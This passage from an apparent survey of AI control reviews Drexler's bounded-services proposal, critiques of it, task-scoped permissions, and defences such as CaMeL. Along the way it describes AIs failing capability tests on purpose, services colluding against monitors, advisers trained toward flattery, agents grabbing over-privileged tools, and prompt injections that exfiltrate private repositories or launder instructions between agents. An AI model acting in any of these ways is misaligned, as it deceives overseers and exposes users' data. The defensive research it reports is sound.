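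The hospital also has to know some things that a real one might not. Free quotas require accurate baseline rates. Input limits require it to know the most a set of facts could reveal without knowing what the facts mean, which is an unusual combination. Fudenberg and Liang leave open how a designer would find inputs with a given floor. The assumption that help and harm score equally matters less. If a failed treatment did three times as much harm as a successful one did good, the hospital would need a 75% chance of success before treating anyone, and it would rank the groups differently, but the overall pattern would stay the same.

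The model assumes that the AI is either perfectly helpful or perfectly hostile, that it never makes mistakes, and that the facts always favour whichever kind the hospital has. If η is a probability, these assumptions probably exaggerate both what the AI can gain and what it can lose. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, assume instead that the AI is biased to some unknown degree. In one of their examples, the right action is a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of a budget that a job needs, and the bias is how much more than that the AI would spend. The designer can do no better than to set a single spending cap, equal to 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, provided that no possible bias exceeds the cap. If the bias is certain to be 0.3, the cap is 0.7. If it is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5, the average is still 0.3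 but the cap falls to about 0.64. So an AI that people understand less well should get less authority, even if its average bias is no larger.

Bergemann and colleagues show that whether the hospital can avoid the problem by testing the AI first depends on how bias varies with ability. They assume that an AI can hide an ability but cannot fake one. If more capable AIs are less biased, the hospital can safely give higher scorers more freedom, because an AI that underperformed on purpose would only get a tighter cap. If more capable AIs are more biased, the hospital would want to restrict high scorers, but those AIs can fail the test on purpose. Testing is then no better than setting one cap for every AI.

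The hospital in Fudenberg and Liang's model also sets the AI's limits only once. A real hospital would see results and could change the limits, though Fudenberg and Liang point out that learning about an AI by using it risks early harm. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, analyses a continuing relationship in which an AI has a reason to behave well now because it could gain or lose permissions later. He finds a case for granting autonomy in stages, although the best schedule need not loosen the limits steadily.

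The model also leaves out rival hospitals. If the AI is aligned, a hospital with the tighter limits scores 150 while a competitor with no limits scores 500, and no one could tell from their results that the cautious hospital had been right to worry.

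## Drexler's proposal to divide superintelligent work into bounded services

In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the hospital could use an AI it barely trusted only by giving up most of the good the AI might do. K. Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report he wrote at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed giving many AI systems small roles instead of giving one system a large role, which would avoid most of that loss. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had made many people fear a single AI agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. Drexler thought such an agent was possible and dangerous, but unnecessary.

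### General ability without a general agent

Drexler's alternative is called comprehensive AI services. A service delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. His favourite example is translation. A superb translation program might need a deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but its job ends when it has translated the text. Bostrom argued that an AI with almost any long-term goal would have reason to gather resources and protect itself. Drexler agrees, but replies that a task with a budget and a deadline gives an AI no such reason, however intelligent it is.

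The services are comprehensive because one of them develops new services. If no system can yet design bridges, someone can ask the development service to create a system that can. Together, the services can then perform any task, although no single system can. Drexler counts this as general intelligence, which he defines as an open-ended ability to develop new abilities.

Drexler thinks separating learning from work seems strange because people do both with the same brain. AI developers can separate them by training a model and then releasing a fixed version that learns nothing further. He applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. AI research consists of many tasks, such as designing chips, devising training methods and building tests, and separate tools could automate each one. Progress could become extremely fast without any system rewriting itself. People could also monitor the laboratory's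 output without slowing the work inside it.

Drexler also expects strong optimisation to make services safer. He argues that optimising a system hard for a bounded task removes whatever does not help with that task, so the components "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". This is persuasive when the developer's score matches the task. Otherwise, optimisation can strengthen behaviour that exploits the mismatch to score well, which Drexler's later writing lists among the remaining risks.

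In the report, Drexler considers it likely that someone will go beyond services and build a general agent unless others actively prevent it, because so many people want to. He argues that buyers would gain little from such an agent, and that superintelligent security services could already be in place to contain it.

### Building a factory with an open agency

In a later essay, published by July 2023, Drexler describes how AI systems might work together on a large project. He calls the arrangement an open agency, in contrast to a single opaque agent. He gives building a factory as an example of suitable work, though the details here are invented.

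Suppose a company wants a battery factory within three years for £200 million. It gives the goal, the budget and a list of possible sites to several planning models, which produce fifty plans. A planner can suggest anything, including a site nobody had considered, but it cannot buy land or hire anyone, and the company discards nearly all the plans. Drexler's 2019 report divides design work further, with one component turning a conversation with the client into a technical specification and another generating, simulating and scoring designs.

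Different models then look for faults. One finds that a site floods, and another that a contractor's price is implausibly low. These critics can warn the directors about a plan but cannot approve or rewrite it.

The company's directors choose a plan, with AI advisers to explain the trade-offs. The directors can reject every plan and ask for more. They cannot check every calculation themselves, so they depend on the critics for much of the engineering.

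Once they have chosen, the company assigns bounded tasks. One agent gets £12 million and four months to order structural steel to a fixed specification. It can pick suppliers and negotiate with them, but it cannot alter the design or spend the roof budget, and its authority ends when the steel arrives.

Finally, monitoring systems compare invoices, deliveries and photographs of the site with the plan. They cannot make payments or edit the records they check, but they can report a discrepancy to the directors, who may then revise the plan. Barings had nobody in Singapore whose role was limited to checking and reporting in this way.

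The factory combines least privilege, bounded mandates and divided authority without using weaker AI. Drexler stresses that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and that large, arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of the roles. The steel buyer might be the most capable model in existence. The company limits the buyer's authority but not its ability, which should make the arrangement easier to sell than one that requires customers to accept a less intelligent product.

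Because the directors rely so heavily on advice, how developers train the advisers matters. Suppose a plan would earn £10 million, and the directors have a 50% chance of accepting it after an honest description and a 90% chance after a flattering one. If the developer scores the adviser on the money the company makes, the honest description scores an average of £5 million and the flattering one £9 million, so training will favour flattery. Drexler proposes scoring advice on how well the plan would do if the directors accepted it. Both descriptions would then score £10 million, and the flattering one would have no advantage. He concedes that competition between advisers may still reward those that tell clients what they want to hear.

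### Is AI development moving Drexler's way?

In 2019 Drexler expected specialised systems to do specialised jobs. Within a few years, a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler (2023), in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, concedes that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought. He also accepts that language models significantly, though not decisively, weaken his argument that a general agent would be more complex than a set of services. But he also finds some support in them, because developers can easily adapt a general model to a narrow role.

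Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, from around the start of 2026, places open agencies in a hypercapable world, where AI has enormously increased people's capacity to design, produce and deploy complex systems. He treats intelligence as a resource for this work, and argues that people can direct it through the same sort of institutions that put astronauts on the Moon. He also argues that AIs in bounded roles can be steadier and more transparent than human staff with ambitions of their own, so "more trust is justified, yet less is required".

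The essay also gives a reason why competition might not eliminate such limits. Suppose two rival countries each hold half the world's resources, and AI could multiply the total a thousandfold. If the value of resources rises with their logarithm, as Drexler assumes, an equal share of the growth is worth ln 1,000, or about 6.9 units, to each country. Seizing 90% of the larger total would add only ln 1.8, or about 0.6. The attempt would be a mistake if it carried more than about an 8% risk of losing the growth altogether, even if it were otherwise sure to succeed.

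That may be good advice for a government considering one enormous gamble. It is less persuasive for a company deciding whether to drop an approval step that delays its product, because the company is competing for this year's customers. Drexler himself says that abundance alone would not make countries secure, and they would also need working defences and ways to verify what their rivals are doing.

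Drexler claims that in the two years before the essay, AI development continued to move toward the approach he proposes. He says that systems with many components had become dominant, and that "agentic" products organised work around tasks instead of letting an AI pursue goals of its own. His main outside evidence is a February 2024 Berkeley AI Research post, which observed that the best results increasingly came from systems with several components.

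Most agents now in use are newer than that post, and they only partly support his view. People do generally give an agent a task that ends, such as fixing a bug, and many products pass work between several models and tools. But a typical coding agent reads the code, plans a change, makes it and tests it, with one general model in charge throughout. Where a product uses a team of agents, they are often copies of one model directed by another copy. The number of components is therefore a poor guide to who holds authority, as it was in Leeson's office, where plenty of staff all answered to him.

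The tasks are also getting longer. Fixing a bug in an hour and running a business for a year are both bounded tasks, but the second leaves far more room for the kind of planning Drexler wanted to avoid. His description fits how companies package AI into products better than how they distribute power within those products.

### Would a single agent do better?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discussed the services model with Drexler several times before its publication. His *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019) presents a dilemma. It is hard to be sure that powerful services are each safe, but weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

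Ngo's example is the post he was writing. It drew on an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that he had formed through reading and conversation and that kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how several services would share that understanding, or how one service would pass it to another that did the writing. He did not object to an AI with parts, but he thought the parts would work much better together if training shaped the connections freely than if people had to specify or understand them.

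Rohin Shah made a similar forecast in his summary of the report, posted on the forum LessWrong under the same title, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected services to arrive first and integrated systems to overtake them once developers had enough data and computing power, as had already happened in computer vision and language processing. Drexler replied by email that a single agent only looks simpler because its mechanisms are hidden, and that something inside it must still do whatever the services would have to do.

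Language models have largely proved Ngo and Shah right about where AI's abilities would come from, but that doesn't mean one system should hold all the authority. An open agency can use a powerful general model in every role, so its services need not be weak. Some understanding is still lost when work passes between them. The steel buyer gets a written specification without the planner's full understanding of why the beams are so thick, so it may choose a poor substitute when a supplier runs out. Human builders already accept this problem. Dividing the work of writing an essay in the same way might ruin the essay, but writing one requires hardly any authority. The difficult cases are jobs that need both a single mind and a great deal of power, such as running a company through a crisis.

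Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) suggests that agency and thinking may be hard to separate. Even a system that only answers questions has to decide what to read and which part of a problem to work on first, and systems that make such choices may outperform those that don't. Alexander also wonders whether training an AI in simulated worlds might produce agents more readily than services, perhaps without the developers noticing.

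The need for some agency does not defeat the proposal, because a company can let a system choose what it reads without giving it a bank account. A bigger problem is that training could produce an agent by accident. Drexler maintains that an AI can learn humanlike skills without humanlike goals, but if training does instil a long-term goal, giving the system a four-month task will not remove it. The company then depends on the limits around the system's role. Alexander expected services to be less effective than agents, which would create pressure to build agents. The essayist Gwern, discussed later, thinks this pressure will turn tools into agents.

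### Could the services act together?

An open agency depends on its parts being independent. If the planners, critics and monitors all worked toward the same harmful outcome, the directors would see a plan that looked sound, favourable reviews of it, and monitoring reports that showed no problems.

Drexler thinks designers can readily prevent collusion between AI systems. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that deal with one another repeatedly and can see what the others do. Designers can use many systems with different training and opposed objectives, give each only the information its task needs, and start each case without any memory of earlier ones. They can also design the process so that one honest critic is enough to expose a deception. Drexler argues that a superintelligent system in this position would realise that it was surrounded by systems unlike itself and that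 joining a conspiracy would be risky.

As with the two keys in the earlier example, extra critics add little protection if they are all copies of one model. In his 2023 update, Drexler says that developers can make language models diverse through training and prompting. Prompting takes less effort but is probably weaker, because it leaves in place any flaws the copies share. Experiments on divided agents, described in a later section, test some of these ideas.

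Relying on a single honest critic also has a drawback that Drexler does not discuss. Suppose ten critics review every plan, and each wrongly objects to one sound plan in ten, independently of the others. About 65% of sound plans will then draw at least one objection. The directors must decide which objections to ignore, although they use critics because they cannot judge the plans on their own.

Drexler's argument concerns systems that answer questions, where it is easy to wipe a critic's memory between questions. A monitor on a three-year building project has to remember last month's invoices and deal with the same agents repeatedly. Drexler says that this kind of memory and repeated contact make collusion easier. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* extends his conclusion to whole projects by saying that practical designs "naturally" set systems against one another. That reasonably describes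 a well-run project, but a company in a hurry doesn't have to run its project that way. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who admires Drexler's work, warns in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* (2026) that it is abstract and avoids some questions.

### Who controls the whole?

Something has to decide which services to use and how to fit them together. Ngo points out that a service able to do this for any task would need a broad understanding of the world and enough time to carry out complicated plans. If it had goals of its own, every other service would be a tool for achieving them. He guesses that Drexler would divide this service into bounded services as well, which again raises the question of how well a divided system can compete.

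Wei Dai, a commenter on Shah's summary, asked what would stop someone from connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and connecting both to the internet. Making a plan to cure cancer is a bounded task, but the plan might involve deceiving or killing people. Shah answered that the plan would at least pass from one service to the other in a form that people could inspect, whereas a single agent might not reveal its plan. He agreed that this did not clearly solve any major problem. Inspection is an advantage of the divided design, but somebody can remove that step to save time.

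Drexler would divide biomedical research among many systems rather than give an AI a goal as broad as curing cancer. People would oversee experiments and clinical trials, as the law already requires. Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, took Drexler to mean that senior officials would have access to powerful planning services and would probably keep them from everyone else. This assumes that fairly responsible organisations develop such services first, which McCluskey found plausible but considered one of the weakest parts of the analysis.

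The hope of using services to contain dangerous agents also assumes that the services will exist for some time before the agents do. Wei Dai did not see how there would be time to prepare if people could assemble an agent as soon as the services existed. The report's answer was that general agents would require conceptual breakthroughs and services would not. Drexler later admitted that language models make general agents easier to build, which badly weakens that answer.

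Ngo also expected companies to remove people from the process. If a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategy, or on another AI's execution of it, shareholders have little reason to keep paying the executive. They might join the two systems and tell them to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

His report nevertheless argues that the pressure to give AIs control is weak where the stakes are highest. Missile defence and high-speed trading need instant decisions, so people will give AIs control of them. Strategic decisions are slower, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also offer a leader excellent options. Leaders seldom give up power voluntarily. Drexler suggests that a leader who is short of time could scan the list of options and make "a quick, gut choice".

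A leader who does that every time has authority in name only. Such a leader is deferring to the AI, which means acting on its judgement without being able to check it, and whoever decides what goes on the list has the real power. Competing planners and critics would help, because they could show the leader what was wrong with each option. But if leaders cannot follow the criticism either, they are in the position Rost describes, with a legal right to overrule the AI but no effective way to use it.

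Dividing the AI's authority does not restrain the person directing the system. In his 2023 update, Drexler expects the dominant threat to be misaligned humans, whether irresponsible, malicious or power-seeking. An open agency that can build a battery factory for a company can also build weapons for a dictator, and its critics will help improve the weapons' design.

### Limiting ability as well as authority

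Drexler limits what an AI may do with its abilities. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, an early 2025 LessWrong post from the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz proposes limiting the abilities themselves as well. The aim is to build systems in a "Goldilocks Zone", capable enough to deliver much of the benefit of superintelligence but lacking the combination of abilities needed to cause a catastrophe. Developers would specify how large a system's effects could be inside and outside its domain, and how easily people could interrupt them in each case. The less certain developers were about the size of the effects, the easier interruption would have to be.

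One of the post's examples is a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs and tests them on cells or miniature organs. It would understand the medical literature and could design experiments, but it would not know enough human psychology to be persuasive or enough computer engineering to copy itself elsewhere. A person or a conventional program would check every experiment for safety beforehand.

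Limited ability provides a second line of defence that an open agency lacks. If Drexler's brilliant steel buyer turned hostile and found a gap in its permissions, it would be able to exploit the gap, whereas a hostile laboratory assistant might not know what to do with one.

Useful and dangerous abilities often overlap. The post says that an AI software engineer should be unable to introduce security flaws deliberately, but an engineer that can find and repair such flaws surely knows how to create them. Mateusz accepts that this overlap is common across domains, and rules out automating AI safety research as a whole because people don't understand it well enough to set the bounds.

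The post's best example of success is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins and has been very valuable to biologists but can do little else. Mateusz was also encouraged by the uneven abilities of general models at the time, such as OpenAI's o1, which could answer PhD-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses properly. Mateusz acknowledged that such gaps might not last, and general models have improved a great deal since. A developer starting from one of them would have to remove abilities that its makers worked hard to add.

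Mateusz argues that bounded AI can prevent a catastrophe only if developers build it instead of unbounded AI, which they will do only if it is safe, capable and nearly as profitable in the short term. Drexler's proposal depends less on everyone's agreement, because he expects customers to prefer services anyway and hopes that security services will deal with the exceptions. A commenter on the post objected that convincing the leading companies would not be enough, since many others would soon be able to build powerful unaligned AI and one of them would. Mateusz replied that people's view of the risks and benefits depends partly on which kind of AI is already widespread, and that it might be possible to change this. A good bounded product could well win over most developers, but a single developer who still preferred unbounded AI could cause the outcome the commenter fears.

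## Permissions set task by task for software agents

Drexler's steel buyer was limited to £12 million, four months and one specification. Few employees have permissions that narrow. A company usually works out what anyone in its finance department might need over a year and gives a new accountant all of it on the first day. Under the principle of least privilege, the accountant would have only the access needed for the current task, but someone would have to change that access every time the accountant started something new. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that companies settled for permissions by job because of that labour.

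Software can do most of the work of setting an AI agent's permissions for each task, because the agent's assignment arrives as text. The software can read the assignment, work out which permissions the task needs and issue them in about a second. Many companies still give an agent every permission its job might ever require and leave those permissions active.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub, a site where programmers keep code in "repositories". With one common kind of access token, a coding agent gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository its user can reach. To summarise the open bug reports in one repository, it needs just two tools, both read-only. The extra access matters because of prompt injection, an attack in which text that an AI reads contains instructions meant to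 redirect it. In 2025, security researchers reported that an instruction planted in a public repository could make an agent read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented this, but it would have been useless for a next task such as repairing broken code.

### One assignment from start to finish

Suppose an accountant tells an agent to find last quarter's unpaid invoices in the company database and email the list to the outside auditor. Under a design first proposed in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), a separate program reads the request before the agent starts and scores each of fifteen permissions by how likely the task is to need it. Riskier permissions need higher scores to pass. In the version Noyan recommends, reading the database is in the riskiest group and needs at least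 0.8, while a low-risk permission needs only 0.4. If the program gives 0.95 to reading the database, 0.9 to sending external email and 0.1 to fetching web pages, only the first two pass.

The system then removes any permission not on the finance department's fixed list and applies rules against dangerous combinations. One rule withholds external email from an agent that can read the database, since with both permissions it could send company data to a stranger. Finance is exempt from this rule because its staff write to auditors as part of their work, but an engineer's agent would lose the email permission.

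A credential service outside the agent's control now issues the two credentials, and the agent starts the task. It cannot fetch web pages because it has no credential that allows it to.

Credentials alone are a coarse check, since an agent given database access to look up invoices could also use it to look up salaries. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that a system should decide whether to allow each use of a tool as it comes up, considering whose authority the agent is using, for what task and on which data. This check could allow a query about invoices and refuse one about salaries.

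Once the agent has sent the email or reached its time limit, the system shuts it down and revokes its credentials, whereas an accountant who did the same task would still have access the next year.

### How well the permissions fitted the tasks

Noyan's September 2026 evaluation tested the step that computes permissions. It used 600 synthetic tasks for a fictional company with six departments, each task labeled with the smallest sufficient set of permissions. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks in about fourteen minutes and tested it on the other 100. To measure an agent's exposure, meaning how much it could abuse, Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 according to its risk. An agent with all fifteen permissions has an exposure of 31.

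The departments' fixed lists removed 27.9% of that exposure, and the lists and the model together removed 84.4%. Many companies already have something like the lists, so it is fairer to measure the model's gain against the exposure the lists had left, of which it removed 78%. The rules against combinations had no further effect, because the model never granted a forbidden pair.

The 84.4% figure counts every permission withheld, including those the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. About a ninth of the remaining exposure was unnecessary. More seriously, 23% of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. If nobody granted the missing permissions, the restriction could reduce the share of tasks the AI completes by as much as 23 percentage points.

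Before running the experiment, Noyan decided that a version fit for real use should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a needed permission, and that at least 90% of the permissions it granted should be necessary, averaged across the fifteen types. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, left 11% of tasks without a permission they needed, but gave 42% at least one they didn't need. With the same thresholds, the small model's figures were 21% and 23%.

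Noyan blames the list of permissions more than the model. "Read the database" covers both a price list and customers' bank details, so even a model that understood every assignment perfectly could not grant access to the prices alone. Splitting such permissions by how sensitive the data is should reduce unnecessary access. It may not reduce false denials much, because they were spread fairly evenly across twelve permissions and a longer list gives the model more chances to leave out one that is needed.

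The rules against combinations guard against an attacker who gets past the model, so Noyan also tested them without the model. They cut the exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one half of the forbidden pair. Noyan concludes that a system should enforce these rules while the agent works, when it can detect whether the agent tries to use both halves.

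The test had only 100 tasks, so the true rate of false denials could be anywhere from about 16% to 32% by chance alone. Every task was legitimate, the same six departments appeared in training and testing, and no agent carried out any of the work. The evaluation is decent evidence that software can guess permissions from a clear request, but it did not test how agents behave when the guess is wrong.

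### Can anyone misuse a credential that was never issued?

Noyan claims that a withheld credential "cannot be misused" however sophisticated the agent becomes. Most defences get weaker as AI gets stronger, because a monitor has to recognise misconduct that a clever agent may disguise. The program that sets permissions only has to interpret the user's request, which it reads before the agent starts, so it can stay small while agents improve.

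Withholding a credential prevents an agent from using it, but the agent may be able to cause the same harm another way. An agent without database access might find a password in a file, or use a tool that has wide access of its own. The guarantees that Parkinson and colleagues offer for their own design assume that no such route exists, and they call this their most demanding assumption. A permission system can account only for the authority it has issued, whereas safety depends on everything the agent can bring about. The agent's ability therefore still matters, because a more capable agent will be better at finding gaps or persuading a colleague to run the query for it.

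The system may also issue the wrong credentials. Noyan concedes that the program will grant too much access if an attacker tampers with the task description, which could happen if the accountant pasted in an email containing a hidden instruction. An agent can also misuse credentials it properly holds. The accountant's agent, for example, could use its credentials to send the invoices to the wrong person. In the terms of the earlier worked example, task-level permissions greatly reduce *L*, the loss that a role permits, when the task is narrow, but hardly reduce it when the task is as broad as running the finance department.

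### Agents that reach for more than they need

When an agent has several tools that would all do the job, it decides how much of its authority to use. *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, a June 2026 study by Yang, Bu and colleagues, found that across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. This result, which Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite, depends heavily on how the study set up its scenarios.

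Each scenario gave the agent six tools, any of which could finish the task. In one scenario, the agent had to change an employee's manager in the company's records. Three ordinary tools did this through the personnel system, with its usual checks. The three powerful ones included a tool that wrote directly to the database and another that used master credentials to update every directory in the company. Yang and colleagues made the ordinary tools fail with temporary errors, such as a server down for maintenance. They counted a case against the agent if it used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

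The 30% therefore largely measures how agents react to setbacks. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 of the 544 scenarios, but switched to one after a single failure in 13 more and after two failures in another 35. The small Qwen3-8B overreached in 65% of scenarios, while GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GLM-5 each did so in fewer than 10%.

Ordinary safety training did not reliably reduce overreach. Learning to refuse harmful requests evidently does not teach a model to wait when a server is broken. One method cut a small Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of overreach rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

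### Making authority cost something

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa want agents to take privilege into account when they plan. Under their proposal, elastic least privilege, an agent starts with a small baseline of access and can borrow more, up to a limit its owner has set. It pays for each minute of borrowed access from a budget that slowly refills. The extra access ends when the loan expires or the budget runs out, whatever the agent does. The agent sees each tool's price beforehand, so it can compare plans, and it can save some of its budget by returning access early.

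The idea of pricing access goes back at least to a 2004 proposal for the American intelligence community. Designers of such schemes worried that constant small decisions about price would burden people. An agent can make those decisions without fatigue, but the prospect of an audit doesn't deter it and it has no incentive of its own to save, so the system has to enforce the budget.

Reading a repository has a power of 1, writing to it 3 and administering it 9. Leaving aside a surcharge for repeated requests, the price is

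cost per minute = (total power borrowed) / (1 − φ)

where φ (phi) is the share of a forbidden combination that is already present. The main forbidden combination consists of text from untrusted sources, private data, and a way to send information out or change things outside. With one of these present, the formula multiplies the price by 1.5, and with two by 3. The system refuses the third at any price. It also remembers, so an agent that has read private data still counts as having it after the access ends.

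Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with an agent repairing code in a public repository. The agent has already read bug reports from strangers, so permission to read the code uses 1 × 1.5, or 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds a second element, and reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3, or 12 units a minute. An agent that reads for six minutes to find the fault and then adds write access for six minutes uses 93 units, including a small surcharge. If it took both permissions for twenty minutes at the outset, it would use 240.

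In a simulated attack, a planted instruction tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gains temporary access to one private repository a minute. By the eighth, access uses 49.3 units of the budget a minute, up from 3.5, and the budget cannot support a ninth. When the agent tries to publish, the system refuses because it flatly prohibits combining access to private code with publishing. This prohibition prevents the theft, while the budget only limits how much private code the agent holds and for how long. The prohibition would also obstruct a programmer with a good reason to move private code into a public project, unless the owner made an exception.

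The numbers in these examples are illustrative. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents actually respond to prices. They added a privilege label and a cost (1 to 10) to every tool's description and ran the 544 scenarios on eight models. The costs were for information only, since the agents had no budget. The labels made the largest difference to Qwen3.5-397B, whose results appear below as percentages of scenarios.

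| What the agent was given | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one | Finished at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4 | 77.2 | 18.8 | 96.0 |
| Costs | 19.1 | 73.0 | 21.5 | 94.5 |
| Instruction to use least privilege | 9.9 | 53.5 | 39.5 | 93.0 |
| Costs and instruction | 2.9 | 39.3 | 51.1 | 90.4 |

Showing the costs halved the problem by the original study's measure (the first column of figures). But the agent mostly tried each ordinary tool once before turning to a powerful one, although any ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. The instruction did more because it told the agent to retry. Even with both the costs and the instruction, the agent used a powerful tool in 39% of scenarios.

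Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite problem. It rarely used a powerful tool, but with nothing extra it finished only 20% of the tasks, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped. Stopping is good conduct if a mistake would be serious, but a customer comparing products might just see an agent that gives up.

### Training agents to use less

Developers can also try to train restraint into the model. Tu and Tu did this with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (August 2026). They specified how much authority was enough for each of 1,500 training tasks on six scales, covering actions such as changing files, reading secrets and leaving lasting effects. The model lost reward for exceeding that amount. For example, if the task was to read a bug report and suggest a repair, making the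 repair counted as excess.

Training raised the share of attempts that succeeded without excess from 64.4% to 98.5% on 500 new tasks. That result came from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, the best run scored 97.6% and the other two about 86%. When Tu and Tu tried the trained model on the scenarios from Yang and colleagues, it overreached at a rate of 45.0%, compared with 45.2% before training. They then trained it on 400 further tasks, half of them modelled on those scenarios, and the rate fell to 38.1%. Adding an explicit instruction lowered it to 26.7%.

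The model seems to have learned restraint mainly in the kinds of work it had practised. Tu and Tu recommend adding such training to permission checks, not replacing them with it. The training lowers *p*, the chance that an agent misuses its role, but does not change the possible loss.

### Needs that nobody foresaw

All these methods require a person or a program to determine what access a task needs, but companies buy agents largely for work where nobody can specify this in advance. If they knew every step beforehand, an ordinary script would be cheaper. Surapani and colleagues observe that agents' flexibility tempts developers to grant them broad access. They want designers to judge a permission system by how often it wrongly denies access and how much it burdens users, as well as by the misuse it prevents.

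Suppose an agent repairing code finds that the fault is in a library another team maintains. The system can refuse access and leave the code broken. It can ask a person, which takes time and helps only if the person considers the request carefully. Or the owner can set a generous limit in advance on how much extra access the agent may borrow, but a hijacked agent could use that access too. Elastic privilege eases this choice by counting the extra access against the limit and then taking it back, but somebody still has to set the limit.

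Even when everyone knows what a task involves, it may have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. About 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, through which programs reach Microsoft's online services, had more than one minimal set, each allowing different operations, compared with 3.2% for Google. In those cases somebody has to decide which unneeded power is less worrying. Users rarely list what is off limits, as *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out, so the agent has to infer it from context.

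The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report puts least privilege first among ten principles for managing agents. It defines the principle as limiting an agent to the minimum its current task and context require, and adjusting that limit as the task changes. An agent that needs more must get explicit authorisation instead of relying on broad permissions granted at deployment. The report does not explain how to find the minimum for a task nobody has done before, and it acknowledges that least privilege is not yet an enforceable regulation.

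Companies will therefore mostly set the limits themselves, and everyday inconvenience will push them to set wider ones. In the elastic scheme from Parkinson and colleagues, if an agent keeps getting the same temporary access, the system suggests that the owner make it permanent. They warn that individually reasonable additions can add up to far too much access. An owner who has spent a month overruling false denials will probably accept most of the suggestions.

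## Dividing authority among several AI agents

Setting an agent's permissions task by task offers little protection when a task needs a dangerous combination of permissions. An agent that handles a company's invoices may have to read messages from strangers, look up private records and send email. The company can instead split the work among several agents, so that the one that reads strangers' messages cannot act on them.

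The main reason to divide authority among several agents is prompt injection, which works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. The model may follow a sentence planted in an email as though the user had written it. Developers can filter out such text, mark it as untrusted or train models to ignore it, but Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that these defences generally rely on learned behaviour and give no firm guarantee. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sent a hundred emails would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

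### A planner that cannot read and a reader that cannot act

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, divides an agent into two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software. The planning model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, and writes a short program that sets out the steps. The quarantined model reads what the tools return, such as emails or database records. It can summarise this material or extract facts from it, but it can't use tools. The interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. It can also enforce the owner's rules, for example by blocking emails that would send private data to someone with no right to see it.

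Peters-Gill and colleagues describe a harmless request to list the sensors on Chiller 6, a cooling machine, that might help detect an overheating compressor. The request went to an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents. Before any agent had looked up a sensor, the orchestrator's planning model wrote the whole program to get the sensor names from one agent, ask a second agent which of them mattered, and have the quarantined model write up the answer.

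The sensor agent also had a planning model, which wrote a program to find the site, request the list and open the file. The agent's quarantined model extracted 12 sensor names from the file. The second agent judged six of the sensors relevant, four possibly relevant and two irrelevant, and the orchestrator gave the user the ten that were relevant or possibly relevant.

An instruction hidden in the sensor file could not have added a step to the sensor agent's program, because the agent's planning model never saw the file. It might still have corrupted the answer by misleading the quarantined model. Outside text can also influence which of the planned steps run. For instance, the orchestrator's program included a second attempt in case the other agent reported an error. Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term control-flow integrity for the guarantee that outside text can select among the planned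 steps but cannot add new ones.

This division works even if the two models have the same flaws. In the experiments, the same model filled both roles. The reader has no tools, so it cannot act, whatever it is inclined to do.

### Secure agents in an insecure system

The weak point comes when one agent asks another for help. The second agent treats the first as its user, so its planning model reads the whole message as a trusted instruction. If the first agent has copied in text from a file or web page, the second agent's planning model trusts text that the first agent handled as untrusted, even though both agents have followed their own rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. In their demonstration with three agents, planted text left the first two agents' programs unchanged but added to the third agent's program an action that the user had not requested.

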